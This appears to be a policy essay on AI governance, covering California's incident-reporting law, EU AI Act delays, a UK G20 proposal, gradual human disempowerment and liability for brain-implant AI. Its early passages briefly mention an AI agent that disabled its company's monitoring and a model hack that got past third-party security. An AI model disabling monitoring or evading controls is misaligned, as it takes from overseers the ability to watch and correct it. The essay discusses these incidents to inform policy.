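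California's threshold for a critical incident is very high. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that losing control of a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill defines such risks as ones that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law therefore covers disasters but not near misses, which are more common and offer a way to learn with much less harm. American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA since 1976.

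OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. It wants the extension to cover incidents in which a model could get past a third party's security and expose confidential information. That definition closely fits the Hugging Face hack but would leave out an agent that disabled the monitoring inside its own company. Lawmakers would learn more if they required a report whenever a model evades a control meant to restrain it.

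Enforcement is another weakness. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accuses OpenAI of at least three violations. OpenAI promises in its framework to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control, but the Midas Project says it then released several models without any tiers. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spends on computing every 13 minutes. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers traded away liability provisions in an earlier version of the bill and weakened it after industry lobbying.

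California has at least started to correct the law. In December 2026, less than five months after the hack, legislators introduced bills on self-improving AI and independent oversight of developers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). But a draft federal law would override, for three years, state rules on developing AI models. If capabilities double every six months, they would grow 64-fold before states could enforce such rules again. That would be acceptable only if the federal rules were good and Congress could update them quickly, and its record on technology gives little reason to expect that.

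### Europe's AI Act

The European Union began by regulating uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The top level consists of nine banned practices, such as social scoring. The second level covers high-risk uses, including software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assists in robotic surgery. Most other AI systems face few duties or none.

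This design suits a slow spread, but the models changed before the law was finished. The Commission proposed it in 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during the negotiations. The member states and the European Parliament then added a chapter on general-purpose models, and the final text appeared in July 2024.

Most of the Act has applied since August 2026, but the rules for high-risk systems have not. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, shows why. Companies can most easily prove that they comply by following official technical standards. The bodies writing those standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026. The EU therefore amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that other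 laws already regulate. The Act will have taken about seven years to go from proposal to full effect, during which AI would become 128 times as capable if its capability doubled every year.

The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only bought time. In a slow spread, the delay is reasonable, because enforcing rules before anyone has written the standards would mostly create paperwork. In a soft takeoff, the delay would do much more harm. But the same amendment added the ninth ban, on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent. That ban took effect in December 2026, about half a year after the amendment, so the EU can evidently act fast on a narrow harm that nearly everyone condemns.

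### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants an international agreement first. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" during the country's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
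- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The Compact is still a proposal, with no agreed text and no signatories. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. So nobody yet knows how to meet the first guardrail's goal. Incident reporting is more practical, because governments could start exchanging reports while they argue about the rest.

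Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, points out that the plan needs the United States and China. Winning their support could take a long time. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) says the government will put the agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law at home, despite pressure from Parliament. California passed its own law first, and other states copied it within a year. Britain could pass a modest reporting law now and bring the results to the G20.

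### Resilience instead of restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan would put most of the effort into resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They argue for this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepts their view that AI will change the economy slowly, but thinks its dangers justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies may sell.

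Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention more extraordinary if it acts on harm not yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Limits on who may develop or release powerful AI can easily do all three. They also doubt that such limits would work. Nuclear non-proliferation was enormously expensive, but inspectors could at least concentrate on enriched uranium. By contrast, the methods for building AI are well known, and open-weight models are only months behind the best. A government serious about enforcement would end up licensing models and restricting open-weight ones. If somebody then found a much cheaper way to train a model, the limits would fail and society would have no other defences.

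They would rather pay experts to find security flaws in hospitals and power grids, and screen orders for synthetic DNA, since these measures help wherever an attack comes from. They concede that governments are bad at this work, which needs money and cooperation from many agencies, whereas restricting a handful of companies takes one order from the president.

The case for resilience is convincing, but the case against restriction is weaker. Chips are a physical constraint, even if better algorithms steadily weaken it. On Kapoor and Narayanan's own theory, hospitals and small government agencies take years to adopt new technology, and the two acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to reform itself. Defenders therefore adapt more slowly than attackers, and a delay of even a few months could help them. Kapoor and Narayanan accept a mild version of this argument,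 saying that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

Resilience also works best against attacks, because people notice them and want to recover. It helps less with changes that most people welcome at the time.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Gradual disempowerment means that people lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them in its institutions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen even if no AI seeks power. Economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well, partly because of voting and consumer choice. Kulveit and colleagues think the larger reason may be that these systems can't run without people.

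In the economy, the process goes roughly like this:

1. AI becomes a cheaper substitute for many workers, and firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't.
2. Companies and students expect more automation and invest less in human skills, which makes AI harder to do without.
3. Income moves from workers to the owners of AI. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of output for more than a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%.
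4. Ordinary people have a smaller share of the money, so businesses have less reason to make what they want.

People might lose economic influence without feeling poorer. Suppose that output triples from 100 to 300 while labour's share falls from 60% to 25%. Total wages rise from 60 to 75, so workers are better off, but they now direct a quarter of the economy's income instead of most of it. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

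Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideas needed people to survive, so a belief that ruined everyone who held it tended to die out. If AI systems write, recommend and eventually read most of what circulates, an idea can spread without benefiting any person. A small early case is "Sydney", a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and a few lines of prompting could later bring out the same personality in another company's model.

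Citizens have had bargaining power because states needed them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan as autocracies that invested in education and became democracies within two generations. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits and uses AI to run its offices and police has less reason to listen to its citizens, so elections might continue but would matter less.

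The three processes also reinforce one another. Companies can spend their AI profits on lobbying and winning over the public, and a weaker public finds it harder to pass laws that protect its income. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this, and that making each AI system obey its designers would not be enough.

The economic part of the argument is the strongest. The political part is less certain, because states already treat some people well without needing their work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their benefits. But pensioners built up their claims as workers and live among working people who expect to be old one day, so they are not a precedent for a country in which hardly anyone works.

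### Small harms that add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a related danger, *accumulative risk*. As Jedlička (2026) summarises it in *Why do we need social singularity?*, AI causes many individually survivable harms, including manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. Together they wear down institutions until one more shock sets off a catastrophe.

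For example, a cyberattack might stop all card payments for a week. A country whose people trust their banks and news would probably cope. After years of layoffs and faked videos, the same attack could cause a bank run or riots, even though no regulator had allowed anything terrible. Checking each product separately would miss this cumulative damage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work has to happen downstream, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. Kapoor and Narayanan's idea of resilience is useful here because these small harms weaken a society's ability to absorb shocks.

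Jedlička thinks both scenarios are implausible as they stand because they show society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition and include only feedback that makes matters worse. Real people organise, vote and fight back. They also respond to what they believe is coming, as when depositors hear a rumour, withdraw their money and bring down a sound bank. Jedlička therefore proposes a *social singularity*, a break in society that people cause because they expect the technological one.

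Jedlička is right that these accounts leave out opposition, which has already begun, with AI workers petitioning the US government and legislators drafting bills. He is less fair about expectations, because Kulveit and colleagues include one such effect, in which companies stop training people for jobs they expect AI to take. They also reply that opposition needs leverage. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and AI would remove that need. Opposition should therefore be most effective early on, so Jedlička's critique gives people a reason to act soon. The critique makes any particular path less likely, but it doesn't clearly reduce the danger, since a violent conflict over AI could also be a disaster.

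### Why visible warnings may go unheeded

Suppose an insurer pays staff to check every claim that its AI decides. Each check costs $10, and one in 50 catches a mistake. If each mistake costs the insurer $200, the checks save it $4 a claim, so it loses $6 on each check. But if a mistake also costs the customer $1,000, the checks save $24 a claim in total, which is more than they cost. An insurer that keeps its checkers still loses business to one that fires them, even though everybody can see the mistakes. Liability would solve this by making the insurer pay the customer's costs too.

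It would not stop a company from gradually losing its expertise. If the AI improves until it makes a mistake in only one claim in 500, the checks save just $2.40, and dropping them is the right decision even for society. But after enough decisions like this one, nobody at the company knows how to settle a claim. Each decision makes sense and harms no one who could sue. The tax system also encourages companies to replace staff, because employers in most countries pay social contributions on staff but not on software.

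Governments compete in the same way. Supporters of delay in the EU spoke of protecting Europe's competitiveness, and a country that taxed AI heavily to protect wages might see data centres move abroad. A sudden, embarrassing event with a date and a victim can still prompt action. The Hugging Face hack led a company to ask for a stricter law and a state to start writing one. A decline in human influence over 15 years would include no such event, so governments would need to decide in advance what to measure and how much decline should trigger a response.

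### Signs that people are losing influence

Wages are a poor signal of when a government should act. In one simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first as AI makes the remaining human work more valuable, then collapse before automation is complete, so a government that waited for them to fall would act late. The table lists some alternative signals.

| Indicator | Worrying change | How it could mislead |
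|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of national income | A lasting fall well below its usual level | People may hold shares in AI companies |
| Consumer spending as a share of output | A fall that outlasts any investment boom | Building data centres lowers it temporarily |
| Share of tax revenue that comes from people's earnings | A steady fall while AI profits supply more | Governments change tax rates for other reasons |
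| How often people overrule AI decisions | Close to zero, although mistakes continue | The AI may usually be right |
| How long an office can work without AI | Days, then hours | Offices may avoid testing it |

The last indicator is probably the most informative, and it would be easy to collect. A tax office or hospital department could switch off its AI for one day a year, much like a fire drill, and record what the staff could still do. If they can't do the work, they probably can't judge the AI's work either, so a rule requiring human oversight would no longer provide a real check.

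The economic indicators could trigger action automatically. A law might require the government to propose changes to taxes or to the ownership of AI companies if labour's share of income stays five percentage points below its long-run average for two years. Such a law would be easiest to pass while employers still need workers and governments still depend on workers' taxes.

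## Rules for a merger of humans and machines

The law usually separates people, who have rights and duties and can be punished by a court for carelessness, from products, which have makers and can be recalled by a regulator if they are faulty. A merger puts a company's product inside somebody's mind, so a rule about the product can also become a rule about the person. It also makes it harder for an organisation such as a tax office to switch off its AI for a day to see what the staff can do alone, because part of the AI is inside their heads.

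### A pharmacist, her implant and a fatal dose

Suppose a hospital pharmacist called Ana has an implant that connects her to an AI model she rents by the month. No implant can do this yet. A doctor orders an unusually high dose of a drug. The model rates the dose as safe, and Ana experiences that rating as a confident hunch of her own. She approves the order and the patient dies. The developer had updated the model the night before, and the old version would have flagged the dose.

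If the model's advice had appeared on a screen, this would be a fairly ordinary case. Pharmacists already use software that checks doses, and they are expected to question it. Ana couldn't question the advice because she didn't know she was receiving any.

| Who might be liable | Why | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | She approved the dose | She couldn't tell the model's judgement from her own |
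| The hospital | Employers usually answer for their staff's mistakes at work | It neither chose nor controlled the implant |
| The model's developer | Its update made the advice worse | A trained pharmacist was supposed to check |
| The implant's maker | Its design hid where the advice came from | The device correctly passed on what the model produced |

Courts can divide damages among several defendants, but they need evidence of what each one contributed. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that the strictest form of federal approval protects the maker of a medical device from many claims under state law. The European Union's new liability rules, for products sold after 9 December 2026, make claims easier by treating software as a product and covering harmful updates. They also let a court presume a defect if the technology makes it too hard to prove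 and the victim shows that it is likely.

A sensible default would be for the developer to pay unless it can show that its advice was sound or that Ana ignored it, because the developer controls the updates and can keep records of them. Ana should still be liable for anything she did knowingly, such as using the implant for work that its maker had warned against. This rule would make implants more expensive, and some developers might refuse to serve pharmacists, which may be the right result if they can't vouch for the advice.

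Investigators would want records of what the model sent and what Ana's brain was doing. The model's record would probably settle most of the case, and the developer should have to hand it over. Recordings of Ana's brain might show whether she hesitated, but could also reveal things unrelated to the death. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended that countries ban the compulsory use of neurotechnology in their justice systems, including tools that claim to decode memories, according to Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026). The recommendation isn't binding. Even under a ban, defendants would face some pressure to share their recordings, because once one defendant volunteers hers to clear her name, the next one's refusal looks suspicious.

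Updates are harder to regulate. In 2017 Abbott offered a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. Patients had to visit a clinic, where they could discuss the small risk that the update would make the device fail. Ana's developer can change her model while she sleeps, and the change may affect how she thinks. A right to refuse every update could leave her implant open to hackers, but without any right to refuse, the developer could alter her judgement whenever it liked. The law could require developers to send security fixes separately from other updates, and to get the user's consent before changing the advice the model gives. She should also be able to go back to the earlier version.

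### Laws on brain data in late 2026

Chile has the best-known law, a 2021 constitutional amendment that protects brain activity and the information derived from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had helped start the reform, bought a headset from the American company Emotiv that records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. José Muñoz, who supported Girardi in court, explains in The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026) that Girardi chose a free licence, so Emotiv kept the recordings in its cloud and he would have had to buy a "Pro" licence to see them. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data.

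The court also told Chile's health authority to make sure the headset complied with the law. In 2024 the authority concluded that the headset was not a medical device because Emotiv didn't market it for diagnosis or treatment. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* points out that this leaves no clear regulator for the scores and profiles that software derives from a consumer headset. A bill with detailed rules had passed the Senate but was still before the lower house in April 2026.

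In the United States, Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* counted five state laws on neural data by the summer of 2026, and Delaware's governor signed a sixth in September. They differ a good deal:

- Colorado protects neural data only when a company uses it to identify someone, as Arnold & Porter's *Neural Data Privacy Regulation* (2025) notes.
- California covers measurements of the whole nervous system but leaves out anything inferred from other data. According to Spivack and Victory (2025), in *State Neural Data Laws, Summer 2025*, the stronger protections apply only when a company uses the data to infer someone's characteristics.
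- Connecticut generally requires consent unless the processing is reasonably necessary. Montana has more detailed consent rules but excludes physical signs of brain activity, Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) reports.
- Delaware will require consent from January 2027. Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation* adds that the law will also cover inferences from ordinary data if a company uses them to reveal something sensitive.
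- Vermont recognises six "neurological rights", including protection from unauthorised manipulation of brain activity.

The legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that protecting neural data is necessary but far from sufficient, because AI can learn so much about people's minds from other information. In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (2026), he calls on lawmakers to rethink how they regulate personal data altogether. Muñoz would base the rules on how companies use brain data, which would suit a merger better than relying on consent. Ana's implant can't work without reading her brain, so she would have to agree to that on the first day, and her agreement would settle little about what the company may do with the data later.

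Most of these laws also deal with information coming out of the brain, whereas Ana's problem was advice going in. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) comes closest to covering it, but doesn't define its terms or set any penalties. The original bill would have let individuals sue, according to Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026), but the final version doesn't. A court would also have to decide whether an overnight update is "unauthorised" if the user has accepted the terms of service. A state advisory council is due to propose definitions and further protections by 15 January 2027.

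The United States has no federal law on neural data. The *Management of Individuals’ Neural Data Act of 2025*, a Senate bill, went to a committee in September 2025. Inside Privacy reports that it would require the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, to study the subject but wouldn't itself give consumers any rights. The FTC can already pursue unfair or deceptive practices, but Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that it has to proceed case by case and can't directly regulate medical devices.

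The broadest text is the non-binding recommendation that UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted in November 2025. According to the UK National Commission for UNESCO's summary, *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, it covers neural data and other signals that reveal mental states, such as eye movements and heart rate. It opposes any coercion to use neurotechnology and says healthy children should not use it to improve their performance. It also says governments should make sure their rules on enhancement don't worsen inequality. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, governments should decide which uses of enhancement are acceptable, which are forbidden and which are allowed only under strict conditions.

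Experts disagree about whether the brain needs new rights, and some think the campaign for them undermines existing ones, Spichak reports. *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act* suggests that the debate may be ending, as several official bodies see no clear need for new rights. Existing privacy rights might well have been enough for Girardi's case, but they help less when a company legally supplies part of someone's thinking. The European Commission's ethics group comes closer to addressing this problem in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's September 2026 statement, *Governing neuro-AI*. The group wants governments to oversee the whole system of devices, models, cloud services and business practices, because the feedback between a brain and an adaptive AI can shape how a person thinks.

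### Approving an implant for someone who isn't ill

The FDA approves a high-risk device by weighing its probable benefit to health against its probable risk of injury or illness. This test favours patients over healthy users. Suppose an implant has a 2% chance of causing a complication as bad as losing ten healthy years, an average loss of 0.2 years. If it improves a paralysed woman's quality of life by a tenth of full health for ten years, she gains the equivalent of one healthy year, five times the expected loss. A healthy man who wants to think faster faces the same risk and gains no health. He may gain a great deal in other ways, but the regulator has no agreed method for weighing a better memory against the risk of a brain haemorrhage.

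Regulators sometimes approve devices for healthy people, as the FDA did in 2006 with silicone breast implants for cosmetic use. But the person who has cosmetic surgery takes nearly all the risk and can see the result. Ana's implant mainly endangered her patient, whereas the FDA mainly considers the people who will use a device. A regulator of enhancement would have to test how a device affects its user's decisions as well as whether it damages the brain.

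American rules have a different gap from Chile's. American law counts a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to affect how the body works, even if it isn't meant to treat an illness. But once the FDA has approved an implant for patients, a doctor can legally offer it to a healthy person, though the company can't advertise it for that use. People could therefore begin using implants for enhancement without the FDA ever approving them for that purpose.

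The European Institute of Bioethics' *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs)* recommends that European law treat therapy and enhancement differently and take a precautionary approach to risk. This is reasonable for a first operation but becomes awkward when a treatment takes a patient beyond normal ability. One paralysed Neuralink user already matches able-bodied people using a mouse, and a strict line between therapy and enhancement would require the company to stop improving his implant once he became faster than them.

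### Employers, armies and the company that made the implant

Suppose ten people apply for one job, each with a 10% chance. One chooses to get an implant that doubles her chance to 20%. If the other nine choose to do the same, without any employer asking them to, everyone is back at 10%, but all ten have had brain surgery. If each operation carries a 2% risk of a serious complication, there is an 18% chance that at least one of them has one.

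UNESCO recommends that neurotechnology at work be strictly voluntary and that workers be able to opt out at any time. Workers can opt out of a headband by taking it off, but they can't remove an implant at the end of a shift. California's AB 1883, which the governor signed in September 2026, is narrower. It prohibits employers from using AI tools to collect workers' neural data but allows for safety uses, according to HR Dive. The law is about surveillance, so it doesn't address employers who prefer to hire people with implants. A ban on asking applicants about implants would help only if applicants who had them had no reason to mention them.

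Soldiers have even less freedom to refuse. The Pentagon's research agency started a programme in 2018 to develop brain interfaces for able-bodied troops. In 2002 two American pilots mistakenly bombed Canadian soldiers in Afghanistan, killing four. The pilots' lawyers argued that amphetamines, an older form of enhancement supplied by the Air Force, might have impaired their judgement, and that the pilots could have been grounded for refusing them. The Air Force blamed the pilots. If a commander can require a soldier to have an implant, the commander should share the liability for what the soldier does with it.

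Unequal access is another worry, which Seth (2024) discusses alongside privacy and autonomy in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*. If implants raise earnings, the people who can afford the first one will find it easier to afford the next. Subsidies would reduce that advantage, but would also make implants more common and therefore harder to refuse. A government that wants both equality and free choice would have to protect the prospects of people who decline implants, for instance by keeping public services and most jobs open to them.

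Anyone with an implant also depends on its supplier. The American company Second Sight had fitted more than 350 blind people with artificial retinas when it ran into financial trouble and stopped supporting them. In Australia, a woman with epilepsy had to give up an implant that warned her of seizures after its maker ran out of money. She had felt that she and the device were one, and tried to buy it. The European Brain Council's *European Charter for the Responsible Development of NeuroTechnologies* (2025) calls for strict security and lifelong care for people with such devices. Regulators could require companies to pay into a fund for this care before anyone receives an implant, and to deposit their software with a third party that could take over. The fund could pay for repairs, but probably not for running a large AI model for thousands of customers.

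Security also matters more as implants do more, because an attacker who can alter an implant's advice, rather than just steal its recordings, might influence every decision the user makes. If thousands of people rent the same model, one successful attack could reach all of them at once. An implant's basic functions should therefore keep working without a connection, and users should have a physical way to disconnect the implant.

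### A right to enhance, and where it might stop

People already change their minds with education, coffee and meditation, and nobody asks them to prove a medical need. The legal scholar Nita Farahany argues for a right to "cognitive liberty", which includes both the freedom to enhance one's own brain and protection from interference. The philosopher John Harris points out that vaccines also improve healthy people. Enhancement can benefit others too, such as the patients of a surgeon who makes fewer mistakes. And if unaided people will fall behind machines, a ban would remove one of the few ways they might keep up.

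The philosopher Michael Sandel, by contrast, fears that a drive to perfect ourselves would leave us with less humility and less solidarity with the unlucky. That is a reason for caution in one's own life, but a weak basis for a ban. The better arguments for limits are that enhancement can put pressure on other people or harm them. Freedom to enhance is worth less if everyone has to enhance themselves to stay employed, and Ana's freedom doesn't include a right to experiment on her patients.

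These arguments support different rules for different situations. An informed adult should be largely free to enhance herself at her own risk, provided there is independent proof that the device is reasonably safe. A hospital, court or army should be able to set conditions on which implants people use in jobs with power over others, just as airlines restrict which medicines a pilot may take before flying. Under these rules, Ana could keep her implant but might have to turn off its advice at work until someone had tested its advice on dosing.

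### Human oversight when the overseer is partly a machine

New AI laws often rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. In November 2026 the European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers called for "meaningful human oversight", with stronger safeguards for uses that are hard to reverse, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026). California's SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to dismiss or discipline workers. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must corroborate the system's decision with relevant supporting information, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

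Suppose a manager's implant runs the same model as the company's personnel software. The software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker, and the manager reads the file and agrees. A human has corroborated the decision, but the review may not have been independent, because the same model may have shaped the manager's judgment.

A second overseer may help much less if both people's implants use the same model. The EU's AI Act requires two people to separately verify a match from certain facial recognition systems before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. If each person misses 10% of the false matches, and their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both. But if half of each person's misses come from a blind spot in the shared model, about 5% get past both, even though the law's requirement for two people has been met.

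The law already restricts people whose judgement isn't independent. A judge who owns shares in a company can't hear its case, and an auditor can't approve accounts she prepared. An overseer whose implant runs the system she oversees has a similar conflict. She could disclose it and hand the case to someone else, or use a different supplier's model. The second option might not make her judgement fully independent, because developers train their models on much of the same data and the models may share mistakes.

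She could also switch off the implant while she decides. But after ten years with it, she may be worse at the job than a colleague who never had one. Pairing her with an unenhanced colleague who can veto her decisions seems safer, as long as the colleague can follow the reasoning. If no unenhanced person can follow it, the colleague's approval would be a formality, and a government would have to decide whether to allow such decisions.

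Employers could test a manager's oversight without collecting the neural data that California's law protects. They could plant mistakes among real cases, including some the software is known to miss, and count how many the manager catches. A manager who catches no more than the software does alone isn't providing oversight, whether or not they have an implant.
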